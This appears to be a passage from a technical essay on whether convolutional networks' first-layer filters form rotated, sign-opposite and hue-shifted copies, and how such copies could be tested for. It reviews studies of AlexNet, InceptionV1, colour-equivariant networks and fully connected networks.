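The guess is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate batch normalisation, since the two versions of InceptionV1 come from separate training runs in different software. Batch normalisation also seems neither necessary nor sufficient for clear filters. AlexNet has clear striped filters without it, perhaps because its eight layers give the gradient a shorter path. ResNet-34 uses it throughout, but Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, found noisy, high-frequency patterns in the first layer of one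 trained on ImageNet.

Kihara and colleagues then trained the same architecture to imitate a network that had learned from an event camera, which records only changes in brightness. The new filters were smooth and included Gabor-like and colour-opponent ones, but accuracy on ImageNet fell from 73.9 to 53.5 per cent. Some of the noise in the first network's filters may come from the display, because they stretched each filter's weights to the full range from black to white. This makes a filter with tiny, useless weights look as prominent as a strong one. However, they also measured how similar neighbouring weights are, and the imitating network scored substantially higher.

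Leftover noise in the filters can make a count miss copies. If noise made up a fifth of each filter's sum of squared weights, the similarity of two otherwise perfect copies would fall from 1 to about 0.8, and a count with a cut-off at 0.9 would miss them. The original InceptionV1 could therefore contain the same families as the TF-Slim version and still yield a much lower count, so a fair count would cover both versions.

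### Rotation is easier to see than scale

Rotation is the easiest transformation to see in the picture, because a striped filter has an obvious direction. Olah and colleagues tested for rotated copies among curve detectors deeper in the network by rotating images that activate one detector and checking that the others responded in turn. First-layer filters can be checked more directly by rotating their weights, because the weights completely determine the filters' outputs before ReLU.

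It is less clear whether the first layer repeats filters at different scales. Olah and colleagues mention scale when describing this layer, but most of their resized copies are in different layers, and a window of 7 by 7 pixels has room for little more than one doubling in the size of a striped pattern.

Chowers and Weiss measured how a trained layer distributes its sensitivity between coarse and fine patterns. They broke image patches down into standard patterns $u_i$, the principal components of the patches, which run roughly from coarse to fine. For a layer with $K$ filters $w_k$, they then calculated

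$$e_i^2=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(w_k\cdot u_i)^2,$$

the average squared response of the filters to each pattern. They call the list of these values the layer's energy profile. Random filters have a nearly flat profile. Trained filters respond most to patterns of intermediate fineness and little to very coarse or very fine ones. The profiles of networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts had a correlation of 0.99, and those of a VGG and a ResNet had a correlation of 0.87.

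A preference for intermediate patterns limits resized copies more than the window alone does. But the profile is an average, so it can't distinguish a layer of medium-sized filters from one that mixes finer and coarser filters. We can reasonably expect a first layer to contain some filters with stripes up to twice as wide as others, but not the long series of sizes that Olah and colleagues found across layers.

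### Pairs of opposite sign

Gabor filters in InceptionV1 almost always come in pairs of opposite sign, which let the layer detect both dark-to-bright and bright-to-dark edges despite ReLU. Researchers observed this pattern by inspection in InceptionV1 but have measured it in AlexNet.

Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, rescaled every AlexNet filter to length 1, which means that its squared weights add up to 1. For each filter $\phi_i$ they then searched the layer for its most nearly opposite partner:

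$$\mu_i=\min_j\,\langle\phi_i,\phi_j\rangle .$$

The angle brackets stand for multiplying the two filters weight by weight and adding up the products. For filters of length 1, the result is their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites. They repeated the search with filters of random numbers. With 96 filters of 363 weights each, as in AlexNet's first layer, a random filter's most nearly opposite partner typically has a similarity of only about −0.13.

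AlexNet's first-layer filters had partners with values much closer to −1 than the random filters did. The effect weakened steadily over the five convolutional layers as the values moved towards zero. Shang and colleagues present the results as histograms, which show that opposite partners are far more common than expected by chance but don't give the number of pairs.

They also changed the activation function to see whether the pairs would disappear. Their replacement, CReLU, applies ReLU twice to each filter's output, once as it is and once with the sign reversed, and passes on both results, so a single filter covers both kinds of edge. In a network trained on ImageNet with CReLU in its first four layers, the similarities in those layers matched those of random filters. This is good evidence that networks with ReLU learn opposite pairs because ReLU removes negative outputs. However, the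 network with CReLU was not an AlexNet, so some of the difference could come from the architecture.

The pairs also seem unnecessary when CReLU keeps both the positive and negative parts of each filter's response. When Shang and colleagues halved the number of first-layer filters in a VGG-type network for CIFAR-10 and switched that layer to CReLU, the average error fell from 6.90 to 6.45 per cent.

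A half turn reverses the signs of an edge filter but leaves a bright-line filter unchanged, so an opposite pair is also a rotated pair only if it consists of edge filters. In the Gabor formula, a half turn changes the phase $\psi$ to $-\psi$ and a sign reversal changes it to $\psi+180^\circ$, and these agree only at phases of 90 and −90 degrees. The AlexNet measurement is therefore also evidence of half-turned copies, but only for edge filters, and it gives no information about quarter turns.

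### A test for rotated copies

One more step would turn Shang and colleagues' procedure into a test for rotation, which anyone with a trained network's weights could run.

1. Rescale every filter to length 1, so that differences in strength don't count.
2. Turn one filter by 90 degrees, moving its red, green and blue grids together.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between the turned filter and each of the 64 filters in the layer, including the one it came from, and keep the highest value.
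4. If the best match is the original filter itself, record the filter as symmetric.
5. Repeat this for every filter, for turns of 180 and 270 degrees, and for mirror images.
6. Run the same steps on layers without copies and compare the two sets of values.

The choice of comparison in the last step matters a great deal, because almost any trained layer would score above the 0.2 or so that is usual for independent random weights. Trained filters tend to be smooth, and smooth patterns match by chance far more often than random noise does. If smoothness left each filter with effectively 15 free numbers instead of 147, the best match among 64 unrelated filters would typically score nearly 0.6.

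A stricter comparison keeps the smoothness of the trained layer but removes its copies. Chowers and Weiss note that their energy profile stays the same under any orthogonal transformation of the filters. If $W$ is the matrix of trained filters, with one filter in each row, multiplying it by a random orthogonal matrix $Q$ replaces every filter with a mixture of all 64 and leaves the profile unchanged. This means the profile can't detect copies, but it also makes the mixtures $QW$ a suitable baseline for a test that can.

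This baseline also separates copies from the steerable mixtures of the previous section. Suppose the trained layer satisfies $WR=PW$, so that a quarter turn only reorders its outputs. The mixed layer then satisfies

$$(QW)R=(QPQ^{\mathsf T})(QW).$$

When the image is rotated by a quarter turn, the mixed filters' outputs before ReLU still change by a fixed rule, but the rule mixes the outputs instead of reordering them. If the trained filters have much better matches than the mixed ones, the trained layer has copies as well as equivariance.

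Coarse edge filters can appear to have quarter-turned copies by chance. For the simplest kind, the slope of a Gaussian bump, the similarity between two filters is the cosine of the angle between them, so a cut-off of 0.9 accepts any filter within 26 degrees of the expected angle. In a group of ten such filters pointing in random directions, about three quarters would appear to have a quarter-turned copy. They would all be versions of one template, but a quarter turn would not swap their outputs because their angles are not regularly spaced. Filters with several fine stripes distinguish angles better, so they provide a harder test.

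The test needs interpolation for a turn of 45 degrees, but not for quarter turns, half turns or mirror images. In a 7 by 7 grid turned by 45 degrees, 12 of the 49 positions would take their values from outside the original window, which leaves 37 for the comparison. Interpolation also weakens fine stripes. Halfway between two pixels, averaging the neighbours reduces upright stripes with a wavelength of 6 pixels to 87 per cent of their amplitude, and those with a wavelength of 3 pixels to 50 per cent. A perfect copy could therefore score well below 1. Drawing an ideal Gabor filter at 0 and at 45 degrees, turning the first by interpolation and comparing it with the second gives the highest score one could expect from a trained pair of that kind.

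Another approach is to fit a formula to each filter and compare the fitted values instead of rotating the weights. In *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters*, Hadji and Wildes (2020) fitted a Gabor-like formula to the filters of AlexNet, ResNet-50 and VGG16 by least squares, and concluded that it describes them well in every convolutional layer. Such a fit gives an angle, a wavelength and a width for each filter, and two filters are rotated copies if they agree in everything except the angle. But the formula has about five adjustable numbers, so a good fit means more for an 11 by 11 filter in AlexNet than for a 3 by 3 filter in VGG16, which has only nine weights per channel.

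### Fitted maps in AlexNet

In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) studied the filters' outputs rather than the filters themselves. They tested whether a simple rule applied inside the network could undo a transformation of the picture. They gave AlexNet transformed ImageNet pictures and inserted an extra layer after its first set of filters, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. This layer moved each output to its corresponding position in the untransformed picture and then combined the channels with fitted weights. If the layer compensates for the transformation, the network should classify the transformed pictures about as well as the originals.

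The table shows how often AlexNet's top guess was wrong. On normal pictures it was wrong 43 per cent of the time. The last column gives the number of first-layer channels, out of 96, that Lenc and Vedaldi classed as approximately invariant.

| Transformation | Error without the fitted layer | Error with it | Invariant channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored left to right | 44% | 43% | 52 |
| Mirrored top to bottom | 75% | 43% | 53 |
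| Turned by 90 degrees | 75% | 44% | 42 |
| Shrunk by a factor of √2 | 61% | 45% | 95 |

AlexNet fails badly on pictures that are upside down or on their side, but a linear rule applied to its first-layer outputs recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy. After the fifth convolutional layer, a fitted rule for quarter turns still left an error of 53 per cent. In Lenc and Vedaldi's figures, a fitted rule for rescaling cut the error from 61 to 45 per cent, although they write that fitting is no better than leaving the features unchanged for either rescaling or left-right mirroring.

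These results support equivariance in the general sense. They are weaker evidence for copies, because Lenc and Vedaldi fitted the maps before ReLU, where mixtures work as well as reorderings. They had found maps after ReLU harder to learn. They also point out that if the picture can be recovered from a representation, that representation has some rule for every transformation. AlexNet's first layer produces 96 outputs for every block of 4 by 4 pixels, which contains only 48 colour values, so even random filters might preserve enough for a linear rule to work. The experiment compares the fitted maps with no map at all. Comparing them with maps fitted to random filters would show how much of the success comes from training.

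The number of outputs each rule combines is a better indication. If every filter had an exact mirrored copy, and the positions of the outputs lined up, each new output would need just one old output. Lenc and Vedaldi limited how many old outputs the rule could use and looked for the best limit. When AlexNet's input pictures were mirrored top to bottom, the best limit was 25, from a neighbourhood of 3 by 3 positions. For HOG, a hand-designed set of features that counts edge directions in small cells, mirroring exactly reorders the features, and the best limit was 5. AlexNet's rule therefore looks more like a mixture than a swap between perfect copies, although some of the 25 terms may correct for imperfect copies or misaligned positions.

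The last column also gives evidence about scale. Lenc and Vedaldi replaced the rules for some channels with a simple rescaling of each channel's own output, and called those channels invariant if the network's performance got no more than 5 per cent worse. By that loose standard, 95 of the 96 channels are invariant when the picture shrinks by a factor of √2. Each filter evidently responds to a fairly broad range of sizes, so the layer has little need for resized copies to handle a change that small. Only 42 channels were invariant to quarter turns, which suggests that most of the others depend on direction. The 42 probably include many of AlexNet's colour blobs, which look similar when rotated.

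### Networks with and without the stripes

Gabor-like filters and colour blobs recur in many networks, but the individual filters vary. *Convergent Learning* (2015) compared four networks trained on natural images and found both kinds in their first layers. In one network, but not the other three, the most active filters were plain black and blue patches. Two training runs may therefore produce similar families with different members missing or dominant, so a count from one InceptionV1 can't show how complete the families usually are.

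In some small networks the stripes hardly appear. Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, trained networks with three convolutional layers on 8,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, using four learning rules. Their first layers contained patches of opposing colours instead of oriented stripes. (Leutenegger has since qualified the claim in the title, which concerns brain recordings and not the filters.) To measure how strongly each filter concentrates on one stripe pattern, he divided the highest value in its frequency spectrum by the average. This ratio averaged 1.99 (standard deviation 0.52) for backpropagation and 1.73 (standard deviation 0.45) for random filters. The averages for the other three rules were between 1.73 and 1.82.

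Leutenegger calls this ratio a coarse measure, and it could miss weak orientation. He also saw patches of opposing colours in his untrained filters. A small grid of random colour values can easily look like a colour-contrast filter, so descriptions by eye need to be compared with chance, just as counts of copies do.

He regards the colour patches as consistent with training on CIFAR-10, whose pictures measure only 32 by 32 pixels. Small pictures can't be the whole explanation, because Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, trained on greyscale versions of the same dataset and obtained 64 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, that Gabor functions approximate. Their network had 11 convolutional layers and learned from 40,000 pictures. It also had an extra layer in front, with a single filter that training made almost perfectly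 round, with a centre and surround of opposite sign. This filter suppresses uniform areas and emphasises edges before the picture reaches the 64 filters. The lack of colour, the larger training set, the greater depth and the extra filter could each have favoured stripes, and the two studies differ in too many ways to show which did.

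## Copies that differ in hue

A pixel's red, green and blue values are coordinates in a three-dimensional space, where greys lie on the diagonal from black (0, 0, 0) to white (1, 1, 1). Colours further from this diagonal are more vivid, and their direction from it is their hue. Hue is therefore an angle around the diagonal, running from red through yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta back to red.

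Changing every hue in a picture by the same amount means rotating all its colours about the grey diagonal. Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023), in *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, give the matrix for this. For a shift by the angle $\varphi$ it is

$$H_\varphi=\begin{pmatrix}p&q&r\\r&p&q\\q&r&p\end{pmatrix},\qquad p=\frac{1+2\cos\varphi}{3},\qquad q,r=\frac{1-\cos\varphi}{3}\mp\frac{\sin\varphi}{\sqrt3}.$$

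At 120 degrees, $p$ and $q$ are 0 and $r$ is 1, so the matrix only exchanges the channels. Red becomes green, green becomes blue and blue becomes red. At 180 degrees, the matrix subtracts each value from twice the pixel's average. The orange (0.8, 0.5, 0.2), with an average of 0.5, becomes the blue (0.2, 0.5, 0.8). Greys stay the same at every angle.

Lengyel and colleagues also show that shifting a picture's hue forward has the same effect on a filter's output as shifting the filter's hue back. Hue copies therefore work like rotated copies. If a layer contains the same pattern in several evenly spaced hues, a hue shift in the picture swaps the outputs among the copies.

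### Turning a filter and recolouring it

The yellow-and-blue filter described earlier is a spatial pattern $s$ multiplied by a colour direction $h$:

$$w(x,y)=s(x,y)\,h,\qquad h=(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,1).$$

The components of $h$ sum to zero, so $h$ is perpendicular to the grey diagonal, and a hue shift of 180 degrees turns $h$ into $-h$.

Since $s$ is an edge, a half turn reverses its signs, and the two operations give

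$$\text{half turn: } s(-x,-y)\,h=-w,\qquad\text{hue shift of } 180^\circ\text{: } s(x,y)\,(-h)=-w.$$

The original filter is yellow on the left and blue on the right. The half turn moves the blue side to the left and the yellow side to the right. The hue shift produces the same filter by swapping the two colours, so applying both changes restores the original.

Olah and colleagues describe this link between hue and rotation. They draw the family as a chart with 360 degrees of orientation but only 180 degrees of hue, because the other 180 degrees of hue would repeat the same filters, rotated by 180 degrees. Over the full 360 degrees of both, orientations 90 degrees apart and hues 60 degrees apart give 24 combinations but only 12 different filters. A chart with 180 degrees of orientation and 360 degrees of hue would also include every filter.

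A filter's negative can be at once a copy rotated by 180 degrees, a copy in a different hue and a copy with its sign reversed. If a layer contains both the filter and its negative, counting the negative once for each kind of copy would make a single match look like evidence for three symmetries.

The identity holds only for two-sided patterns. Lines and round spots look the same after a half turn, so their hue and orientation vary independently:

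| Filter | After a half turn | After a hue shift of 180° | Range that covers the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey edge | Signs reversed | Unchanged | 360° of orientation |
| Grey line | Unchanged | Unchanged | 180° of orientation |
| Coloured edge | Signs reversed | Signs reversed | 360° of orientation, 180° of hue |
| Coloured line | Unchanged | Signs reversed | 180° of orientation, 360° of hue |
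| Coloured round spot | Unchanged | Signs reversed | 360° of hue |

First layers contain coloured patches as well as coloured edges. Flachot's (2022) doctoral thesis, *On the Color Vision of Deep Neural Networks*, reports both single-opponent and double-opponent units in the early stages of networks. Double-opponent units respond strongly to colour patterns but hardly at all to a uniform colour, like an ideal coloured edge filter. Single-opponent units also respond to a uniform colour, and the identity need not hold for them.

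It also fails for filters that mix colour with brightness, because a hue shift rotates only the coloured part of the weights. For example, an edge filter with weights only in its blue grid has $h=(0,0,1)$. A half turn gives the equivalent of $(0,0,-1)$, while a hue shift of 180 degrees gives $(\tfrac23,\tfrac23,-\tfrac13)$. The cosine similarity between the two filters is only 0.33.

### Do the hues go all the way round?

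Hue copies are easier to test for than rotated ones, because $H_\varphi$ can be applied to the weights at any angle without interpolation. One could shift the hue of each coloured filter in small steps and look for the best match in the layer at every step. For filters that share a spatial pattern and ignore brightness, the similarity is the cosine of the difference in hue. If a layer has that pattern in six evenly spaced hues, a shifted filter is never more than 30 degrees from the nearest of them, so the best similarity never drops below about 0.87. With four evenly spaced hues it can drop to 0.71, and with two opposite hues it can drop to 0.

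Olah and colleagues don't report a measurement like this for InceptionV1. The closest evidence comes from studies of which colours units in other networks respond to.

*Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network* (2018) found that AlexNet's colour-responsive first-layer units were broadly tuned to two directions in colour space. Any such filter would be broadly tuned, because its output before ReLU is a weighted sum. Its response to a hue therefore falls off as a cosine and is still half its maximum 60 degrees from the preferred hue. If the two directions are about 90 degrees apart and each occurs with both signs, the layer has four hues, which coarsely sample the hue circle. A hue shift of 90 degrees would then permute matching filters, while a shift of 45 degrees would put each filter halfway between two of the four hues.

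Rafegas and Vanrell (2017), in *Color Representation in CNNs*, also found that a network's early stages represent colour edges along a few opposing pairs of colours. The network covered the hue circle widely only beyond the first layer, in units that respond to areas of a single colour. *Color for object recognition*, which covers three networks, seems to conflict with this. It found that preferred hues were broadly distributed in early layers and fell mainly along a blue-orange axis in late ones. The results are compatible if "early layers" includes the second layer and beyond. For the first layer alone, the evidence favours a few preferred hue directions over an even spread around the hue circle, but most of it comes from studies of a single network.

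A network's design also affects which colours it separates. In *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020) trained 2,490 models in nine settings. Many of the models had a bottleneck, a second layer with very few channels. Deep networks with a tight bottleneck learned a simple code of opposing colour channels in that layer, while shallower networks without a bottleneck learned a complex, non-linear colour system. The hues found in one network may therefore reflect its architecture as much as its training photographs.

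A first layer also has a limited number of filters for colour. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, measured colour selectivity in VGG-M, an ImageNet classifier with 96 first-layer filters. For each unit, they averaged the image patches that activated it most, giving more weight to stronger responses. They found the line in colour space along which the colours of this average patch varied most, and measured its angle to the grey axis. At 0 degrees the average patch varies only in brightness, and at 90 degrees only in colour.

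By this measure, about 40 per cent of VGG-M's first-layer units were colour selective, compared with 30 per cent in the second layer and around 20 per cent in deeper ones. The exact shares depend on the threshold for calling a unit selective. Rafegas and Vanrell (2016), in *Color spaces emerging from deep convolutional networks*, also found that colour selectivity falls with depth. If 40 per cent of InceptionV1's 64 first-layer filters were coloured, there would be about 26 of them, enough for two of the twelve-member families above. That would be too few to cover many hues at many orientations and several sizes.

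The share of coloured units may also depend on the training task. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) found slightly less colour selectivity in the image encoder of CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, than is usual in object-recognition networks. It suggests that learning to read text in pictures might have turned some colour units into pattern units, but this is a guess, since the comparison doesn't isolate reading from the other differences in training.

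### The colours of photographs

The usual explanation for the preferred hues is that some colours are more common in photographs than others. Rafegas and colleagues write that the colours their units prefer coincide with colour biases in ImageNet, but they don't quantify the match. A small calculation shows how such a bias could single out two colour directions.

Shadows and shading change all three colour values of a pixel together, so the values are strongly correlated. Suppose red, green and blue each have a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.9. The variance along the grey diagonal is then $1+2\times0.9=2.8$, and in every direction at right angles to it, $1-0.9=0.1$. The variance in brightness is therefore 28 times the variance in any hue direction, and it is the same for all hues.

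The correlation of green with both red and blue could plausibly be higher, say 0.95, because green light lies between red and blue in the spectrum. If the correlation between red and blue stays at 0.9, the variance is still 0.1 along the line from orange to blue, but only 0.03 along the line from green to magenta. In this illustrative case, a small imbalance between the channels breaks the symmetry of the hue circle and leaves two uncorrelated colour directions, one with three times the variance of the other.

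The study of AlexNet found that the two colour directions in its first layer were also decorrelated, which makes the code efficient because neither direction repeats information from the other. It compares them with the main colour directions in the primate thalamus, a relay between the eye and the visual cortex. The blue-orange axis in the late layers of the three other networks also fits the calculation. Daylight varies along roughly the same axis, from the blue of open shade to the orange of a low sun.

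Networks can learn similar axes without object labels. Harris and colleagues cite work by Wang and others, who trained a model on natural images using independent component analysis, a method that looks for statistically independent patterns. Its first layer learned oriented edges with three kinds of contrast: dark-light, yellow-blue and red-green. This supports the view that the axes come from the photographs rather than the classification task. The names of the axes are approximate. Harris and colleagues note that researchers dispute even the primate "red-green" axis, which some describe as magenta-cyan.

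If training followed these statistics closely, a first layer would have more or stronger filters along the common colour directions and gaps elsewhere. Randomly distorting the colours of the training pictures, which the InceptionV1 team found somewhat helpful, should even out the hues. Photographs also contain some edge directions more often than others, so the filters can cover orientations unevenly too.

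### Grey stripes and coloured patches

Most fine-striped filters in a first layer are nearly grey, while most strongly coloured ones have broad patches or a single soft edge. *Local Unsupervised Learning for Image Analysis* (2019) found a similar division in filters learned without labels. It compares them with cells in the primate visual cortex, where some regions respond to orientation and brightness and others to colour regardless of orientation. It also shows, for comparison, the first-layer filters of AlexNet and ResNet-18, which learned from labelled ImageNet pictures.

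Colour statistics are a plausible reason. A painted wall or a leaf keeps roughly the same hue while its texture and shading change the brightness from one pixel to the next, so fine detail is mostly in the brightness. Colour differences are also weaker than brightness differences, and a filter has to add up more pixels before a weak signal stands out from the noise. If this explanation is right, a network trained on artificial pictures whose hue varies as finely and strongly as their brightness should learn filters with coloured stripes.

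In AlexNet, the division between coloured and colourless filters matches a division in the network itself. Its designers, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, split it across two graphics processors, with 48 first-layer filters on each. In every training run, the filters on one processor became largely colourless and those on the other largely coloured, though which processor had which kind could change between runs. Both groups received the same red, green and blue values. But each second-layer filter took input only from the first-layer filters on its own processor, so filters that were useful in combination had to be on the same processor. A small difference in the random starting weights could have made one group slightly more sensitive to colour, and training then increased the difference.

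This wiring may partly explain the separation between coloured and colourless signals that the 2018 study reports in AlexNet's early layers. ZFNet, a closely related network trained on one processor, isn't split into halves, and Harris and colleagues describe edge and colour information as mixed in its first layer. InceptionV1 isn't split this way either, but it also has both types of filter. The wiring seems to affect where the coloured filters end up, while the two types have another cause.

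The grey filters complicate any test for hue equivariance. A perfectly grey filter gives the same output after every hue shift, so it passes without having a copy, just as a round filter passes a test for rotation. If 60 per cent of a layer's filters are nearly grey, the layer will score well even if its coloured filters have no hue copies, so the coloured filters need a separate score.

It is unclear how much a network needs colour, even when it has many coloured filters. When Rafegas and colleagues removed the colour from test pictures, VGG-M's top guess was wrong 51.1 per cent of the time, up from 27.5 per cent. But VGG-M had been trained on colour pictures, so grey ones were unfamiliar. In *Learning Color Equivariant Representations*, Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette (2024) trained some networks on grey pictures instead. Their error on CIFAR-10 was 8.5 per cent, compared with 7.9 per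 cent for networks trained in colour, and on a set of car photographs their error was slightly lower than that of the colour-trained networks. Colour filters appear to be useful to a network that has them, but a network trained without colour can largely make up for their absence.

### Networks with hue copies built in

Lengyel and colleagues cite naturally occurring hue copies as a reason to build them into a network. Their first layer learns one version of each filter and computes the others with $H_\varphi$, usually at 120 and 240 degrees. Later layers use cyclically reordered copies of their weights, so that information about the shift is preserved throughout the network. They also normalise the red, green and blue input channels with one shared mean and spread, because after the usual separate rescaling a hue shift is no longer a rotation about the grey diagonal.

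Hue copies helped in an experiment where small networks learned to name both a digit and its colour. Some of the 30 combinations were rare in the 1,514 training pictures. Averaged over ten runs, the network with hue copies was right 91.4 per cent of the time, and an ordinary network 71.6 per cent. With hue copies, a network that has seen many red sevens and few blue ones can use the same shape filters for both.

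The experiments on photographs used ResNets, with narrower layers in the hue-equivariant versions so that all networks had about the same number of weights. The table gives accuracy on normal test pictures, then average accuracy on test pictures with hue shifts from −180 to 180 degrees. The version with hue copies has them only in the first two stages of the network. "Colour jitter" means random recolouring of the training pictures.

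| Test pictures | Ordinary network | Hue copies | Ordinary network with colour jitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 | 66.8% / 13.4% | 68.4% / 33.3% | 68.8% / 68.4% |
| Stanford Cars | 76.5% / 55.6% | 77.1% / 68.2% | 80.6% / 80.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7% / 85.3% | 93.9% / 91.4% | 93.0% / 92.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.3% / 47.0% | 72.2% / 62.1% | 69.2% / 69.1% |
| ImageNet | 69.7% / 54.7% | 70.0% / 62.3% | 69.4% / 67.1% |

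Hue copies make the networks much less sensitive to recolouring without lowering accuracy on normal pictures, but training an ordinary network with colour jitter works even better. On the flower dataset, a hue-equivariant network did best at shifts of −120, 0 and 120 degrees, the angles covered by its copies, and worse in between. Combining hue copies throughout the network with colour jitter in training worked better than either method alone on this dataset, with an accuracy of 74.2 per cent on normal pictures and 73.9 per cent on shifted ones.

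The ordinary networks may have hue copies in their first layers despite their poor results on shifted pictures. A flower's colour helps to identify its species, so later layers can depend on particular hues even if the first layer handles all hues equally well. Fitting a linear rule to the first-layer outputs, as Lenc and Vedaldi did for upside-down pictures, would show how much of the loss arises after the first layer.

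Shifting the hue of a real picture can produce values that pixels can't hold, a limit that doesn't apply to filters. For example, shifting pure blue, (0, 0, 1), by 180 degrees gives (0.67, 0.67, −0.33), but a pixel can't have a negative blue value. Clipping that value to zero and shifting back gives (0.22, 0.22, 0.89), a paler blue than the original. Lengyel and colleagues acknowledge that clipping makes their networks only approximately equivariant, though they found it had little practical effect.

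Yang and colleagues consider it a more serious problem. They shifted a picture's hue with the rotation matrix and then shifted it back, which left an error of more than 7 per cent for every number of evenly spaced hues they tried except one and three. Shifts of 120 degrees are safe because they only exchange the channels. Their network recolours the input picture instead of the filters and adds the shift directly to the hue value, which always gives a valid colour. With this method, a shift of 180 degrees turns pure blue into pure yellow, (1, 1, 0), which differs from the rotated colour only by a grey of 0.33 in each channel. A pure colour-contrast filter does not respond to that grey, so the identity between half turns and hue shifts holds under either definition of a hue shift.

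With three hues, the two designs performed almost equally on coloured digits. When the test digits had hues absent from training, both had an error of 1.8 per cent, compared with 57.4 per cent for an ordinary network. With four hues, the error was 2.1 per cent for Yang and colleagues' design and 3.1 per cent for the older one.

On normal photographs, the benefit depended on the dataset. Yang and colleagues' four-hue network had a lower error than an ordinary ResNet on cars (20.4 against 25.4 per cent) and pets (27.4 against 31.5 per cent), but a higher error on CIFAR-10 (8.8 against 7.9 per cent) and CIFAR-100 (34.7 against 32.0 per cent). Cars of the same model come in many colours, so a network gains from recognising a shape in any of them. Where colour is less of an obstacle, complete sets of hue copies can take up capacity that an ordinary network would use for other patterns.

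## Copies in fully connected networks, and what convolution removes

A convolutional layer applies each filter at every position in the picture, so it doesn't have to learn shifted copies. A fully connected network has a separate weight from every pixel to every first-layer unit, so it has to learn the same edge detector twice to use it in two corners of the picture. According to Olah and colleagues, when such a network learns a visual task, its first layer fills up with Gabor filters at different positions, orientations and scales.

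They cite no experiment for this claim. The closest match to their wording comes from a paper they mention a little later, Bergstra, Courville and Bengio (2011), *The Statistical Inefficiency of Sparse Coding for Images*, which has the subtitle "One Gabor to Rule Them All". It concerns sparse coding, a method that learns from pictures without labels. Sparse coding rebuilds each picture $z$ as a weighted sum of patterns from a learned dictionary,

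$$z\approx\sum_i x_i\,w_i,$$

and keeps most of the weights $x_i$ close to zero. Each pattern $w_i$ has a value for every pixel, like a first-layer filter in a fully connected network, but the patterns only have to describe pictures, not sort them into categories.

Bergstra and colleagues observe that dictionaries learned from photographs consist mostly of similar edge detectors, repeated at many positions, sizes and angles. To find out how much of this is repetition, they built a version that learns only one pattern and makes the rest of the dictionary by stretching, rotating and shifting it. They trained this version and an ordinary dictionary on 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, then used each to rebuild pictures outside the training set. The version with one pattern needed about half as many terms to reach the same accuracy. Its pattern was a Gabor-like edge, and 100 pictures were enough to learn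 it.

This goes beyond judging similarity by eye, because the copies of one template had to replace the whole dictionary. However, the comparison is biased towards the single template, because an ordinary dictionary can't learn well from 5,000 pictures, and many of the patterns in the larger dictionaries were copies of whole training pictures. One edge filter and its copies can evidently describe small photographs well, but a dictionary trained on enough data might also contain useful patterns of other kinds.

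### Classifiers trained on photographs

For networks that learn from labels, the evidence is weaker and partly contradicts the claim. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, write that fully connected networks don't develop local, repeated filters in ordinary training on image classification. For example, in Neyshabur's *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (2020), the first-layer filters had weights spread across the whole image after ordinary training on CIFAR-10, though neighbouring weights tended to have similar values.

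Neyshabur then switched to a training method that, at each step, pulls every weight towards zero by a small fixed amount and sets the smallest weights to exactly zero. The filters became local, although they used only scattered pixels within their neighbourhoods, and accuracy rose from 78.6 to 85.2 per cent. The method uses no information about which pixels are neighbours, and shuffling the pixels of every picture in the same way would not affect its accuracy. The filters must therefore have become local because of correlations in the photographs. Neyshabur doesn't describe these filters as Gabor filters.

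More data also makes filters more local. In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) trained large fully connected networks on up to 12 million ImageNet pictures, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They displayed 25 first-layer filters from each of several networks. When they augmented the data by mirroring and cropping pictures and blending pairs of them, the filters became more structured and more local as the number of training pictures grew. Without augmentation, even filters trained on the full set had little structure. Cropping moves objects around, so the augmentation itself may have helped make the filters local.

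Bachmann and colleagues make no claim about Gabor filters or copies, and their display would hide some of them because it shows only the largest of the three colour weights at each pixel. An edge filter with weights (½, ½, −1) on its yellow side and (−½, −½, 1) on its blue side would appear as ½ and 1, which hides the change of sign.

Their networks also have no activation function directly after the first layer, so the next layer mixes the first layer's outputs before any ReLU-like function acts on them. The argument that ReLU favors copies over mixtures therefore doesn't apply to these filters. The network could detect the same edge in many places even if every first-layer filter looked like a mixture of several edges.

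The most direct support for the claim comes from Pellegrini and Biroli (2021), *Sifting out the features by pruning*. They trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units on about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, without data augmentation. After training, they deleted the 30 per cent of weights in each layer that were closest to zero, reset the others to their values from early in the first training run, and trained again. About 13 rounds removed 99 per cent of the weights. Accuracy rose from below 9 to above 12 per cent, which is poor by modern standards but far above the 0.1 per cent from guessing among 1,000 categories.

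First-layer units started with 3,072 weights each and kept about 31 on average. In the units that kept the most, the surviving weights formed compact patches, often vertical or horizontal lines. Some units had alternating positive and negative stripes, much like Gabor filters, and others had patches of opposing colours. Pellegrini and Biroli also found very similar filters at different positions. Removing the best-connected units reduced accuracy much faster than removing the others, so the network relied on these patterns.

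They picked the clearest examples by hand and did not count the copies, so this evidence has the same weakness as the InceptionV1 evidence. Pruning may also have helped create the patterns, since the surviving weights went through many more rounds of training. But it can't have created them without information from the photographs. When Pellegrini and Biroli trained on smaller and smaller parts of the dataset, down to 2 per cent, the surviving connections became less and less local, and their number per unit eventually looked like the result of random deletion.

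### Shifted copies from artificial pictures

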